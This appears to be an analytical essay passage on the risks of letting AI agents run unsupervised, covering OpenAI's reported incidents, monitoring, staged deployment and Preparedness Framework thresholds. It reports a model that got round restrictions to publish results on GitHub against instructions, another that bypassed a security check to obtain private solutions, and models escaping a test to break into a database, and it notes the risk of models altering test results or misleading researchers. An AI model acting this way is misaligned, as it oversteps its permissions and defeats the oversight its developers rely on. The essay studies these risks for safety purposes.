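An agent left alone may fail at its job, but it may also exceed its authority, for example by opening files it has no permission to use, even if it completes the job. Longer runs give it more opportunities to do this. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000 for each hour an agent runs. A single eight-hour run would almost certainly finish without such an incident, but 100 researchers who used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers did in October could expect one about every two days.

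OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents of this kind with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was good at novel problems as well as long ones, and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one test it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions that should have prevented this, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around them and then published its results.

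OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Catching the failure didn't undo its effects, so the assumption that a caught failure does no harm doesn't hold here. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but a monitor that followed the whole run could have noticed the problem, because the model openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user.

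OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and it trained the model to retain them better. If agents retain their limits less well as a run goes on, the risk per hour rises, and the constant rate in the example is too optimistic. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

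OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. A day after the report, OpenAI announced that other models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into a database at Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

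Persistence explains only part of the first incident. The model also found a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about, which is much like discovering an unstated rule in an unfamiliar game. It needed both abilities to get out, though OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the danger came from each. As agents get better at novel tasks, their developers will find it harder to foresee what they might do and to write rules against it. One model's good safety record may also be weak evidence that the next will be safe, because the older model may have stayed within its limits only because it wasn't able to exceed them.

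Skill at novel tasks also doesn't guarantee that an agent understands what its user wants. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, yet Mowshowitz reports in another post on thezvi that most of the feedback he saw was negative, and that the model often misreads requests or does more than the user asked. Some people working on hard mathematics praised it, and all of this evidence is anecdotal. The contrast is understandable, because an agent can test its guess about a game's goal by playing, while at work it may learn that it guessed wrong only after acting on the guess.

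Companies can limit the damage by expanding an agent's permissions in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI relies most on isolation during training, when it knows least about how a model behaves, and now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. An alert within that time might have come soon enough to stop the GitHub submission, which took an hour, but it would come too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in its first minute.

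### What OpenAI's risk thresholds measure

AI developers also use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

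The framework applies these levels to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The last category covers automated AI research. "Long-range autonomy" is only a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing tests and descriptions of the possible harm. So the framework has no threshold for how long a task an agent can complete, and none for how well it copes with novelty. (In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was looking to revise the framework.)

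In July 2026, OpenAI stated that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model it released to the public at that level, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The system card lists five tests behind this assessment:

| Test | What the model has to do |
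|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster program for a calculation on an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model for a competition |

These tests are closer to METR's tasks than to the ARC Prize Foundation's games. They come from a field in which developers train their models heavily, and at least four of them have results that a computer can measure. They involve some novelty, because improving a well-optimised training program may need a new idea. But no test requires the model to choose a research question or judge whether a line of work is worth pursuing. The threshold therefore mostly concerns skill at well-defined AI research, and length and novelty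 are only factors in it.

Scores on the games would have been a poor substitute. With adapted harnesses, Sol scored 98.2% and Astra 100%, yet OpenAI placed them on different sides of the threshold. Their scores differ more with the standard harness, at 54.9% and 70.3%, but those scores also depend on how well the models take notes.

A High rating means that a model is capable enough to do serious damage if it is misused or goes wrong, not that it is reliable enough to do research unsupervised. One danger OpenAI describes is that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work may look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but if it gets past the checks, OpenAI could rely on it when building and testing later models. In the delegation calculation this is an uncaught failure, and nobody could quantify the harm when deciding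 whether to let the agent work alone.
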